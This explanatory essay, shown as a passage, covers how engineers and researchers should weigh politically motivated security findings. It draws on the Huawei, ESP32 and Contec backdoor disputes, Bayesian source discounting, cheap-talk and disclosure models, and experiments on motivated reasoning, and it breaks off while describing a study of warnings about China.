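# How technical communities react to safety findings that seem politically motivated

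## Security claims, their evidence and their political use

Governments and companies often publish findings that technology from a rival country is unsafe, and engineers must decide how far to believe a publisher with something to gain. In March 2019, British authorities and a US official interpreted the same findings differently. A British centre had spent years examining source code from Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment. The *Annual Report 2019* of the HCSEC Oversight Board, which supervised the centre, attributed the flaws it found to problems with "basic engineering competence", and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. In CBS News' *Senior U.S. official gives Huawei "failing grade" in U.K. review*, an unnamed senior US official said "You can't tell what's intentional" and saw the same flaws as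 a possible "bug door", a weakness that looks like bad workmanship but may be deliberate.

Neither reader was impartial. The US government had effectively banned Huawei in 2012 and was pressing its allies to keep the company out of their new mobile networks. The British agency had staked its policy on managing the risk, and a Huawei executive sat on the board as deputy chair. Both were reading a politically charged finding, meaning a safety or security claim whose publisher gains politically or commercially when people believe it. A sensible reader gives such a claim somewhat less weight because its publisher had a motive to make it whether or not it was true. This reduction is called the source discount, and how large it should be is a question of probability.

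The technical community of security researchers, engineers and AI researchers is best placed to look past a claim's publisher, because its members can judge a technical claim for themselves, as officials and the general public mostly cannot. They can still reject a claim because of who made it (unwarranted dismissal) or believe it because it suits their own side (uncritical acceptance), in either case without weighing the evidence. Both are faults in how a person reached a view, so the view may still be right.

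Doubt about a security claim can also be well founded. In March 2025 the security firm Tarlogic announced a "backdoor" in the ESP32, a Bluetooth and Wi-Fi chip made by the Shanghai company Espressif and used in millions of consumer devices. *Tarlogic discovers undocumented HCI commands in Espressif's ESP32 module*, published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), described 29 undocumented commands, some of which can read and rewrite the chip's memory. The researcher Xeno Kovah objected that chip makers routinely include such commands, and that if Espressif's were a danger, so were those in millions of chips from Texas Instruments and Broadcom. Hackaday's *The ESP32 Bluetooth Backdoor That Wasn't* (2025) summarised his argument for hobbyists. Espressif (2025) added that nobody could trigger the commands over Bluetooth or the internet, though it promised a software fix to remove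 them. By then Tarlogic had replaced the word "backdoor" with "hidden feature", as eeNews Europe's *Backdoor found in Espressif Bluetooth microcontroller* reported.

The comments under Hackaday's article also contain both errors. One reader was right to doubt Tarlogic's finding but gave a bad reason, claiming without evidence that a competitor had paid the company. Another suspected a whitewash and wondered about pressure from China, although other commenters had explained that anyone able to send the commands already controls the chip.

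### Flaw claims, intent claims and exposure claims

Much of the confusion in these disputes comes from treating different claims as one. Suppose a company in one country makes a router, offices in another country buy it, and a security agency there publishes a warning about it.

The agency might say that the router accepts a fixed password, the same on every unit, which lets a stranger take control. This is a flaw claim, meaning a testable claim that a product contains a specific weakness. The agency supports the claim by naming the software version and giving the steps to reproduce the flaw. Anyone with the router, including its maker and researchers in countries that distrust the agency, can then try the password. Publication rarely endangers a secret source, because the evidence is in the product. But if the agency learned of the flaw by spying on the maker or on other hackers, even the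 date of the warning may reveal something about the source. The published details also help attackers until the maker issues a fix.

The agency might also say that the maker's engineers planted the password on purpose, perhaps on their government's orders. This is an intent claim, which says that a weakness or an attack was deliberate or directed by a state. Trying the password cannot show whether the claim is true. Useful evidence would be a development history naming whoever added the line of code, internal messages, an employee's testimony, or proof that the state's hackers used the password before anyone else knew of it. The maker or intelligence services hold most of this evidence. If the agency quotes an internal message, the maker's government learns that someone has access to such messages and can use the short list of recipients to work out who.

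In an exposure claim, an agency says that a router maker's government could compel the company to cause harm, whatever the router does today, for instance by ordering it to send customers a malicious update. The evidence is mostly public and includes the text of the laws, the ownership of the company and the control it keeps over devices after sale. Lawyers can check it as well as engineers can. The British government, in evidence to a committee of the UK Parliament, listed factors for classing a telecoms supplier as high risk, including its scale in British and foreign networks and the quality and transparency of its engineering. An outsider can check a supplier's market share, but it is harder to check how likely the foreign government is to use its power, and an agency's judgment of that may rest on intelligence it will not publish.

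Each of the three claims can be true or false regardless of the others. If the maker removes the password, the flaw is fixed, but the fix doesn't show why the password was there. The exposure claim is also unaffected, because the channel that delivered the fix could later deliver an attack. Finding no backdoor therefore does little to rebut an exposure claim, and a long list of bugs is weak evidence of espionage.

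### Backdoors and bugs

A bug is a mistake, whereas a backdoor is a hidden means of access that someone put in a product on purpose. *Backdoors* (Thomas and Francillon, 2018) proposes a similar academic definition, an intentional construct that undermines the security users expect and that the system's builders know about but its users don't. It divides a backdoor into four parts. In the invented router, these are the input source (the login page), the trigger (the fixed password), the payload (the code that runs when the password matches) and the privileged state (full control). The analyst must find all four and also show that the developers meant the construct to be there, from the change history if the code is open or by comparing successive versions if it is closed.

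Definitions of "backdoor" vary. *ROSA* (2025), a paper on finding backdoors by automated testing, counts a forgotten debugging login as an "unintentional" backdoor. By contrast, Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, requires intent, access and a lack of user consent. Two competent engineers can therefore agree on what the code does but disagree on whether to call it a backdoor, while a newspaper reader may take the word as an accusation of spying.

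The code alone may not show whether a weakness was planted, because a careful saboteur will imitate a mistake. The code-hosting company GitHub called such imitations "bugdoors" in *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) and conceded that a good backdoor can look exactly like a normal programming error. Its analysts looked for other signs, the most blatant being the takeover of an account with permission to change the code. In a random sample of 521 security advisories, they tied 17% to openly malicious behaviour. This suggests that most reported weaknesses are honest mistakes, but the sample came from shared open-source packages, where planting something is easy, so it is a weak guide to equipment from a single manufacturer.

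*Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025), a report by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives detailed technical evidence for its claim about a Chinese-made hospital monitor. It describes a routine in the monitor's built-in software that switches on the network connection and contacts a fixed internet address belonging to a university. If the routine finds the expected file there, it copies the whole folder over the monitor's own programs without checking where the files came from. The report includes the commands. CISA staff also built a mock network with an invented patient and watched the monitor send out the patient's readings as soon as it started up.

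On intent, CISA's staff argued that no normal update system works this way and that a bare numerical address gives its owner some deniability. Their text was more cautious than their title, referring at one point to "what resembles a reverse backdoor".

The security firm Claroty already knew of the routine. Its researchers had bought a monitor, unsoldered its memory chip to read the software, and in 2022 used the routine to take over a monitor on stage. But in *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?*, its response to CISA's warning, Claroty judged the routine "most likely not a hidden backdoor". Contec prints the address in its manuals and tells hospitals to assign it to a server on their own premises, and the researchers could start the update only by pressing a button while the monitor booted. On this account, the designers had foolishly chosen a public internet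 address instead of a private one.

The manual is strong evidence against concealment but weaker evidence about motive, since a maker who wanted deniability would benefit from having an innocent explanation in print. Claroty qualified its own judgement with the phrase "absent additional threat intelligence". The dispute mattered less to hospitals than to diplomats, because both CISA and Claroty advised hospitals to limit the monitor's connections. CISA told them to take it off the network, and Claroty told them to block the address.

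### Attribution and secret evidence

Intent claims also cover attacks. Suppose intruders use the router's password to enter a hundred offices, and the agency names a foreign military unit as the culprit, a step called attribution. Investigators usually start from indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as file fingerprints and server addresses. They seldom catch an attacker in the act, so they compare these traces with the habits of known groups (Kuehn 2023). The agency can publish the indicators so that every office can search its own records for them. A match means the same intruders probably got in, but it does not show who employs them, because intruders rent servers and copy one another's tools.

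To link the tools used in an attack to a government, investigators need other evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* describes them tracing the servers that controlled the malicious software and then asking why the attacker would want that victim. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, includes informants, intercepted communications, history and geopolitics, and notes that holding a party ultimately responsible is to a very large degree a legal and political matter. An engineer can check the early steps, but engineering training is not much help with the later ones, even with full access to the files.

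Full access to the evidence is rare. *Background to "Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections"* (2017), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives the standard reason, which is that releasing the basis of a judgement would expose "sensitive sources or methods" and endanger future intelligence collection. The agencies publish a confidence level instead. High, moderate or low confidence describes the strength of the evidence and reasoning, not how likely the event is. In the same assessment, the CIA and FBI had high confidence that the Russian government had tried to help Donald Trump's election chances, and the NSA had moderate confidence. Outsiders can see that people with access differed somewhat, but not what they differed about.

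*Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023) compares 164 attributions by the United States, Germany, Australia and Japan. Only some mentioned evidence, and only a few gave a level of likelihood or confidence, though references to evidence became slightly more common over time. A government can therefore issue much the same statement whether it has excellent secret evidence or almost none. The need for secrecy explains why the evidence is missing but gives sceptics no reason to believe the claim.

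### Checking claims about AI models

Whether outsiders can check a finding about an AI model depends heavily on how its maker releases it. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it themselves. If a government laboratory finds that such a model obeys malicious instructions more often than its competitors do, a sceptic can repeat the test on the same model, provided the laboratory publishes its questions and scoring. Tests of a model available only through a company's website are harder to repeat, because the company can change the model at any time.

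Open weights are much less useful for judging intent. The parameters are billions of numbers without comments, and a slanted or unsafe answer may come from a deliberate choice, the training text or neglect. The exposure of users' questions depends on where the model runs. The maker's app sends them to the maker, while a downloaded model on a machine with no outside connection sends nothing.

### Five questions, and a biased record

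The same five questions can be put to any politically charged finding, whether it concerns Huawei's equipment or a chatbot:

1. Who made the claim, and what did they stand to gain?
2. What evidence did they publish?
3. Who could check that evidence?
4. How did specialists react?
5. What did later work establish?

The answer to the third question affects how much weight the fourth deserves. When specialists can't check a claim, their agreement or disagreement mostly reflects their opinion of the publisher. The fifth question often has no answer for claims about intent, and even when it does, the answer may not reach everyone. Espressif, for example, complained that some media had kept the word "backdoor" after Tarlogic withdrew it.

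The fourth question is the hardest to answer because most reactions survive only as quotations, posts and official statements, which over-represent outspoken people. An engineer who found the warning about the monitor plausible and simply blocked the address left no public record. Government staff with access to secret evidence usually cannot comment, and company employees may need permission. Reporters look for quotable remarks. One software specialist's blog post, The Shape of Code's *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report* (2019), makes fun of the British board's "meandering management report" and its boast of world-class researchers. The post shows that one reader was irritated, but not what network engineers in general thought. The Hackaday thread is also skewed, because its commenters chose to post on a site for people who like taking hardware apart. One of them disclosed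 that he worked for Espressif.

Such reactions can show which arguments people made and whether they addressed the evidence or only the publisher, but counting them cannot establish what share of specialists believed a finding. Corrections deserve more weight than remarks because the person making one has to concede something. Tarlogic stopped using the word "backdoor", which had earned it headlines. Within a month of its warning about the Contec patient monitor, CISA updated its advisory to include a vulnerability reported by Claroty, which had criticized the warning.

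## When it is rational to discount a motivated source

A publisher's motive weakens its accusation as evidence, and probability theory gives a way to work out by how much. Take the invented router again. Before anyone publishes anything, an engineer puts the chance that it contains a serious flaw at 0.20. Then a report appears claiming that it does. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the engineer this sum:

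posterior odds = prior odds × P(report | flaw) / P(report | no flaw)

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.20 becomes odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. P(report | flaw) is the probability that this publisher would have issued this report if the flaw were real, and P(report | no flaw) is the probability that it would have done so if the router were sound. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, describes as a measure of how much more consistent the evidence is with one hypothesis than with its rival.

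### Working the numbers

Suppose the publisher is a testing laboratory with no stake in the matter. It reports a flaw 90% of the time when the flaw is real and 10% of the time when it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.10, or 9, so the engineer's odds that the flaw is real rise from 0.25 to 2.25. That is a probability of 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69.

Now suppose the publisher is a government agency that would like the router off the market. It would report a real flaw with probability 0.95, because it searches thoroughly. It would also accuse a sound router with probability 0.60, perhaps by exaggerating a trivial bug or trusting a doubtful source. The ratio is now about 1.58, and the engineer's belief rises only to about 0.28. The source discount is the gap between 0.69 and 0.28, and all of it comes from the 0.60 probability of a false accusation.

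All these figures are invented, and in a real case people would argue mainly about the 0.60. The publisher's past record helps in estimating it, and so does whether anyone could catch a false claim. An agency that expects outsiders to test its report, and would suffer if they refuted it, accuses sound products less often. If the 0.60 dropped to 0.30, the engineer's belief would reach about 0.44. It can therefore be rational to discount the same agency's claims slightly when it names a fixed password in a particular software version and heavily when it says that a foreign government ordered the password.

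Silence from an eager accuser is also informative. If this agency examines the router and publishes nothing, the ratio is 0.05/0.40, and the engineer's belief falls to about 0.03, almost as low as after silence from the disinterested laboratory. This inference holds only if the agency actually examined the router.

A hostile agency's motive can justify discounting its accusation, but motive alone can't justify treating the accusation as evidence that the product is sound, as some readers do. A motive to accuse makes an accusation more likely whether or not the flaw exists. In the extreme case, the agency accuses regardless, so the probability of an accusation is 1 with or without the flaw, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and the engineer's belief stays at 0.20. The economist Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls such a signal neutral, since it is equally likely whatever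 the truth and leaves every prior unchanged.

The engineer should go below 0.20 only with reason to think that the publisher is more likely to make an accusation when it is false. An agency that breaks into foreign networks might behave this way, keeping the real flaws it finds for its own hackers and denouncing products in which it has found nothing. If it accused 30% of flawed routers and 60% of sound ones, its accusation would lower the engineer's belief to about 0.11. But this specific theory about the agency's behavior needs its own evidence.

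Likelihood ratios from independent reports multiply. If the disinterested laboratory tests the router after the agency's report and finds the same flaw, the odds become 0.25 × 1.58 × 9, or about 3.56, and the probability is about 0.78. The laboratory's report alone would have brought the engineer to 0.69, so the agency's report still adds some evidence. If the laboratory finds nothing, the probability falls to about 0.04. The reports are independent if the laboratory's mistakes don't depend on the agency's, as when the laboratory buys its own router and writes its own test. If it reruns the agency's script and the script is faulty, it will mostly reproduce the agency's error.

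An admission against interest can outweigh all of this. Suppose the router's maker confirms the flaw. Perhaps only half of makers with a real flaw would admit it, but hardly any would confess to one that didn't exist. With probabilities of 0.50 and 0.01, the ratio is 50 and belief in the flaw rises to about 0.93. The maker's confession is stronger evidence than the laboratory's report, even though the maker is a much less reliable reporter of flaws.

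Readers have to identify the source's interest correctly. A manufacturer may admit carelessness to escape a charge of sabotage. In the Huawei case, harsh British criticism of the company's engineering conflicted with the security agency's policy of managing the risk. The agency's view that the Chinese state had not caused the flaws suited that policy, so readers should discount that view somewhat more.

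### Why unverifiable talk loses information

The odds rule treats a publisher's habits as fixed. In practice, publishers choose their words knowing that readers will discount them, and readers know this too. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this situation as a game. A sender knows some fact, such as how severe a flaw is, and sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects both of them. Economists call the message cheap talk when the sender loses nothing by sending it and is free to say anything, true or false. An intelligence agency's unsupported statement about a foreign government's intentions is close to cheap talk.

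A simple version, from the economist Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024) for a course at MIT, can be solved by hand. Severity is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100. The engineer wants a response that matches the severity, while the agency always wants one 10 points stronger, and both dislike a miss in proportion to its square. If the engineer took the agency's figures literally, the agency would add 10 to each. The engineer would then subtract 10, the agency would add 20, and so on, until exact figures conveyed no information.

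The agency can still credibly send two crude messages, calling any severity below 30 "minor" and anything above it "serious". The engineer responds to "minor" with 15 and to "serious" with 65, the averages of the two ranges. At a severity of exactly 30, the agency would like a response of 40, which is 25 points from either. Below 30 it prefers the response to "minor", and above 30 the response to "serious", so it has no reason to shift the boundary. Both words are truthful, but the engineer has lost most of the detail about severity.

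Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing, the sender reveals only which band the truth lies in. The closer the two sides' preferences, the more bands there can be. With a gap of 5 points, the agency can use three bands, with boundaries near 13 and 47. With a gap of 25 points or more, there is only one band, and the engineer learns nothing. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof, but the theorem stands.

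The bands of severity are also uneven. For a sender who tends to exaggerate, the low band is narrow and the high band is wide, so "serious" from an alarmist agency could cover a wide range of risks, while "minor" is fairly precise. As with an admission against interest, though to a lesser degree, the report that runs against the sender's bias is more informative.

Some senders want the same response whatever the facts. If a government wants the router banned in every case and has no evidence to show, its statements have a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't inform the engineer. Such a sender may still be able to make credible comparisons. Wolitzky's lecture includes an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and wants only to make a sale. By saying which good is better, the seller raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains as well. Similarly,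 an agency that wants people to stop buying foreign routers might still be believable about which of two foreign routers is worse. Wolitzky has doubts about how robust the result is, because a seller with even a slight private preference for one good might choose the message based on that preference.

### What missing evidence implies

Much of what a security agency could publish can be checked, which changes the strategic situation. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a separate line of theory, going back to Grossman and Milgrom, in which a sender can withhold information but can't lie about it.

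In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) argues that buyers always expect the worst quality consistent with what the seller has disclosed. The example is a seller of apples. Buyers know that a box holds up to 100 apples, that the seller has counted them, and that anyone can count them after the sale. If the label promises "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. If there is no label, the buyer assumes that the box is empty. Sellers can foresee this, so they state the true number.

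In the Stanford lecture slides *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith shows the same process with students' grades, spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, an employer will assume that a silent student has about 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then gains by revealing their grade. That lowers the average of the silent students to 2.45, so more of them reveal their grades, until only those with the lowest grades have any reason to stay silent.

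Milgrom reaches the same conclusion about suspicion in his version, where a salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of them. The salesman then reports the few that favour him most, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the weakest item reported. The same reasoning applies to a common kind of safety report. If a government laboratory runs hundreds of tests on a rival's product and publishes the five most alarming results, a reader should assume that none of the others was more alarming than the mildest of those five.

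An accuser can disclose how strong its evidence is. The agency in the earlier example accuses 95% of flawed routers and 60% of sound ones. Some of its accusations are detailed, with steps that others can repeat, and the rest are bare. The agency can easily give these steps if it has found a real flaw, but usually can't if it has found nothing. Secrecy rules would stop it from giving steps that it does have. The figures below are again invented.

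| Accusation | P if flaw | P if no flaw | Belief, starting from 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, agency free to publish | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Bare, agency free to publish | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Detailed, secrecy rules apply | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| Bare, secrecy rules apply | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.21 |

When the agency is free to publish, a bare accusation lowers the engineer's belief to 0.06, well below the starting point. Belief drops because an honest accuser would almost certainly have supplied steps, not because of hostility. Under secrecy rules, the same accusation leaves belief almost unchanged, because agencies issue the same statement whether they have good evidence or none.

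Milgrom's result depends on the buyer being able to tell when the salesman is holding something back. Smith's slides cover two ways later theorists relaxed the conditions for full disclosure. Disclosure may have a cost, in which case a sender with moderately good evidence may rationally withhold it. Or the sender may have nothing to disclose and no means of proving it, the case Dye (1985) studied in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. Senders with bad news can then hide among those with no news. Intelligence agencies face something like both problems. Publication can expose a source, and outsiders can't tell an agency that must stay silent from one that has nothing. Smith also mentions a standard complaint that the cost models set the same cost for everyone. An agency's best evidence may come from the source it most needs to protect, so missing evidence may even be more common when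 the case is strong.

In Good Authority's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations*, the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson describe how governments have handled this choice. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy released detailed spy-plane photographs of Soviet missiles. The photographs were conclusive, but releasing them did considerable damage to American intelligence sources and methods. Before the 1960 election, the American public worried that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. President Eisenhower had photographs showing that it was not, but he kept them secret and let the worry continue. A reader applying Grossman's rule would have wrongly taken his silence as a sign that the Soviet lead was real. Later, the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia had carried out nuclear tests but gave no details, and Russia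 dismissed the claim as groundless.

Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often want to reveal other states' violations but fear exposing their sources. Governments' reluctance to publish is therefore often sincere. An engineer should ask whether secrecy could plausibly have blocked the particular evidence that is missing. This is far more likely for an intercepted message than for the steps to reproduce a flaw.

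### Rational discount and motivated reasoning

Bayes' theorem specifies how to update on a likelihood ratio but not how to estimate one, and Kahan argues that political bias enters in the estimate. An engineer who wants the truth estimates the ratio by asking how often the publisher accuses sound products. In identity-protective cognition, a person instead sets it according to how believing the report would affect their standing in their group. They may then update correctly on that biased ratio. Solution aversion, which means doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the remedy, biases the ratio in a similar way. For example, an operator who would have to remove ten thousand routers may find the evidence against the routers weak.

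The probability model does not include the remedy, because the router either accepts the fixed password or doesn't, whether the agency recommends a free update or a national ban. Solution aversion predicts that people will believe a finding less as the remedy becomes more painful, even when the evidence and the publisher stay the same. Kahan cites an experiment in which people with pro-market views rated the evidence for global warming as stronger after reading about geoengineering, a technical fix that might make limits on emissions unnecessary. But in security disputes the remedy can also be a clue to the motive. An agency has more reason to accuse if it calls for a ban that would benefit its own country's manufacturers than if it asks for an update, so some extra doubt is rational. To test for solution aversion, a researcher would have to change the remedy without changing what the publisher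 gains.

Identity-protective cognition predicts that two engineers with the same prior and the same knowledge of the publisher will still give its findings different weight if they belong to different camps. It also predicts that an American engineer would dismiss a Chinese agency's warning about American chips but accept an American agency's warning about Chinese routers, although both agencies have the same kind of motive. Under the probability model, that difference is rational only if one agency has a better record or shows more of its evidence. A reader protecting an identity may also find a claim less likely after a hostile source makes it, without any theory about why that source would prefer false claims.

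Observers rarely see these predictions in isolation. Kahan gives an invented example of six people who read a study supporting human-caused climate change. All six judge the study's findings three times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, so none of them is biased. Before reading it, two of the three Democrats and one of the three Republicans think the claim is more likely true than not. Afterwards all three Democrats do, but still only one Republican. One Democrat starts at odds of 0.5 to 1 and ends at 1.5 to 1. One Republican starts at 0.01 to 1, so tripling the odds makes no visible difference. The other two Republicans have seen the study before and already taken it into account. A pollster would find the parties further apart and might well blame partisanship.

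Judging a source by its conclusion can also be rational, although it looks like prejudice. Suppose two engineers each think there is a 0.50 chance that an agency is as good as the disinterested laboratory and a 0.50 chance that it calls half of all products flawed at random. One puts the chance that the router is flawed at 0.20, and the other at 0.80. When the agency reports that the router is flawed, the first engineer's trust in the agency falls to about 0.34, and the second's rises to about 0.60. Both have updated correctly on the same report, and they now disagree about the agency as well as the router.

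In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) explain that people who believe something because they want to believe it respond to news much like people who have good prior reasons to believe it. To tell the two apart, they use the fact that the odds rule gives the same answer whatever order the information arrives in. If people reach a different final belief when they learn who backs a claim before reading the evidence than when they learn it afterwards, they are not following the rule alone. Little and Nunnari found no such order effect when people merely learned which party supported a proposal, but a clear one when people had to argue for a side.

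That result matters for engineers because those who state their opinions publicly are often arguing. Kahan suggests that an ordinary citizen loses nothing by being wrong about climate change, since one person's belief has no effect on the risk, but may lose friends by breaking with the group. An engineer posting on a forum about a router they will never install is in much the same position, whereas one deciding whether to leave that router running in a hospital has a strong reason to get the answer right. Expertise may not protect either engineer from bias. US surveys find the widest political disagreements among the most cognitively sophisticated partisans, but *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) points to limitations in the experiments that seemed to show biased processing was the cause.

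Independent replication is harder to dismiss than the original accusation. The engineer who put the probability of a flaw at 0.28 after the hostile agency's report should raise it to about 0.78 once the laboratory has found the same flaw. To stay at 0.28, the engineer would have to think the laboratory was just as likely to report the flaw in a sound router as in a flawed one, and should be able to give a reason unrelated to the agency.

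## Experiments on how politics changes belief in a risk

An experimenter can hold a finding fixed and change only the politics around it, which is never possible in real disputes over routers or apps. Psychologists and political scientists have mostly run such experiments on climate change and gun control, with members of the American public as participants. A few experiments deal with a foreign threat. Very few participants have been engineers or security researchers.

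### The remedy attached to a finding

In *Solution Aversion* (2014), Campbell and Kay gave Republicans and Democrats the same statement, that global temperatures would rise 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, and a proposed policy. Some participants read about a carbon tax or other regulation, and others about free-market measures such as green technology. According to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), 22% of Republicans who read about regulation believed that temperatures would rise by at least 3.2 degrees, compared with 55% of those who read about free-market measures. The policy made no difference to Democrats' belief.

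The effect is not confined to Republicans. In an experiment on violent home break-ins, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen when the proposed solution was looser gun laws. Both experiments varied only the proposed solution.

The 33-point gap among Republicans is large, but the estimate is imprecise because the experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each. If the climate experiment had 188, half of them Republicans, then about 47 Republicans read each version. The margin of error on the gap would be about 18 points, so the true gap could be from about 15 to 50 points.

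Some of the 33 points could also come from ordinary distrust of the source, since a reader who sees a forecast paired with a carbon tax may guess that a supporter of carbon taxes chose the forecast.

Later work supports the direction of the effect more than its size. Graham Dixon of Ohio State University, whom the Niskanen Center interviewed, co-wrote a study in which conservatives became more accepting of climate change after reading about possible free-market solutions. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested climate messages more generally. Its five replication studies of three well-known messages, with 3,216 participants in all, found limited evidence that the messages persuaded people. In a further test of the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans, six shifted several attitudes by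 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes.

The effects also differed little between the parties, which counts against any theory that a message tailored to conservatives will mainly move conservatives. Campbell and Kay both co-wrote the paper. The megastudy measured general attitudes and behaviour, whereas the 2014 experiment measured belief in one forecast that participants had just read, so the new results don't refute the old one. Still, a security agency hoping to win over sceptics by recommending a milder remedy would be wiser to plan for a gain of a few points than for 33.

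In *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found that reading about geoengineering made the evidence for global warming seem stronger to people with pro-market views. Participants judged the strength of evidence, not just how far temperatures would rise, which is closer to an engineer's task than what Campbell and Kay measured. However, later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether learning about solar geoengineering, which would reflect sunlight away from the Earth, changes support for cutting emissions. In some of them, support rose.

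### Deciding who is an expert

People who can't assess the evidence in a security warning must decide whether its author knows the subject. In 2011 Kahan and colleagues published an experiment on that decision. Participants were asked whether a supposed scientist who took a position on a disputed risk was a "trustworthy and knowledgeable expert". The researchers grouped participants by their values, including egalitarian communitarians, who favour equality and collective responsibility, and hierarchical individualists, who favour established authority and individual freedom.

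According to a summary of the results in The Journalist's Resource, 88% of egalitarian communitarians accepted the scientist as an expert when he stressed the risks of global warming, and 86% of hierarchical individualists did when he said the risks were low. When a scientist said that concealed firearms were highly risky, 80% of egalitarian communitarians and 23% of hierarchical individualists accepted him as an expert.

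Part of that split may be rational, since someone confident that concealed firearms deter crime has some reason to doubt a scientist who says the opposite. But people who do this repeatedly end up counting mainly the scientists who agree with them as experts, and then sincerely believe that expert opinion is on their side. In a dispute between two countries, officials on both sides could therefore claim expert support without lying.

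### Numerical skill and political bias

In one of the field's best-known experiments, Kahan and colleagues tested whether people misread unwelcome evidence only because they lack skill. If so, engineers would seldom do it. Participants read about a study, saw its results in a table of four numbers, and said what the results showed. The study was about a new treatment for skin rashes for some participants and gun control for others.

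Reading the table correctly means comparing proportions, because a quick glance gives the wrong answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crime fell in 200 cities with a gun ban and rose in 100, while it fell in 80 cities without a ban and rose in 20. Crime fell in 67% of the cities with a ban and in 80% of those without one, so the cities without a ban did better, even though 200 is the largest number in the table. The researchers chose at random which conclusion the numbers supported, so the correct answer suited the politics of some participants but not others.

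When the question was about a skin treatment, participants with higher numeracy (skill with numbers) did substantially better. When it was about gun control, numeracy helped only if the right answer suited the participant's politics, so the most numerate participants were also the most politically divided. Kahan's team concluded that skilled people use their skill selectively, to defend their group's position. If that were generally true, technical training would mainly make engineers better at explaining away findings they dislike.

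Other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce the result. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*) list one successful earlier attempt, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. They class a replication by Persson and colleagues (2021) as mixed, but other researchers describe it as unsuccessful.

*Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) found that politics biased how people read the data, but that high numeracy did not make the bias worse. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) found no such bias. Its 1,114 participants read tables on subjects such as masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on every subject. In some scenarios, though, accuracy depended strongly on whether the table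 showed an increase or a decrease. Perhaps members of both parties had the same expectations about the disease, and these affected how they read the numbers.

Kahan objected to the claim that his result had failed to replicate. In emails published in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, he told Ballarini and Sloman that their study differed from his in sample size and in how much its participants varied in numeracy and ideology. They acknowledged the point. Kahan was defending his own finding, but his objection was sound, because a sample with few very numerate or very partisan people can easily miss an effect that depends on them.

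Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to address the objection. They preregistered it, publishing their plan before collecting data, and confirmed with one of the original authors that their panel was representative enough. In January 2022 they tested 2,355 Americans, about twice as many as in the original. Each participant saw a table on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

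Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. Numeracy helped about as much with unwelcome answers as with welcome ones (slopes of 0.110 and 0.111). Kahan's effect should have appeared as an interaction between numeracy and whether the answer suited the participant's politics, but that interaction was 0.002 and not statistically significant (P = 0.94).

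This is strong evidence against the effect in general, but weaker evidence on gun control, the original topic, because only about 470 participants, roughly a fifth of the total, saw the gun-control table. Their results showed the opposite pattern to Kahan's. Political fit changed accuracy by 19 points among the less numerate and by 2 points among the more numerate, though the interaction was not significant (P = 0.089). Taxation was the only topic with a pattern like Kahan's, and that pattern was not significant either.

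The evidence was stronger for ordinary political bias than for the numeracy effect. Stagnaro and colleagues tested whether the bias merely reflected participants' existing beliefs about each policy. After they adjusted for those beliefs, the gap shrank only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Some people seem to misread data for political reasons, but the effect is modest, and in this study it was about the same regardless of how good people were with numbers.

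### Warnings about China and TikTok

Experiments that vary who delivers a warning more closely resemble the disputes over foreign technology. In September 2023, researchers ran a preregistered experiment on whether a threat from China unites or divides Americans. They showed 3,335 Democrats and Republicans a short text, based on US intelligence assessments, warning that China was building a world-class military, stealing information and subsidising its firms. They randomly attributed the warning to the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts. A control group read no warning.

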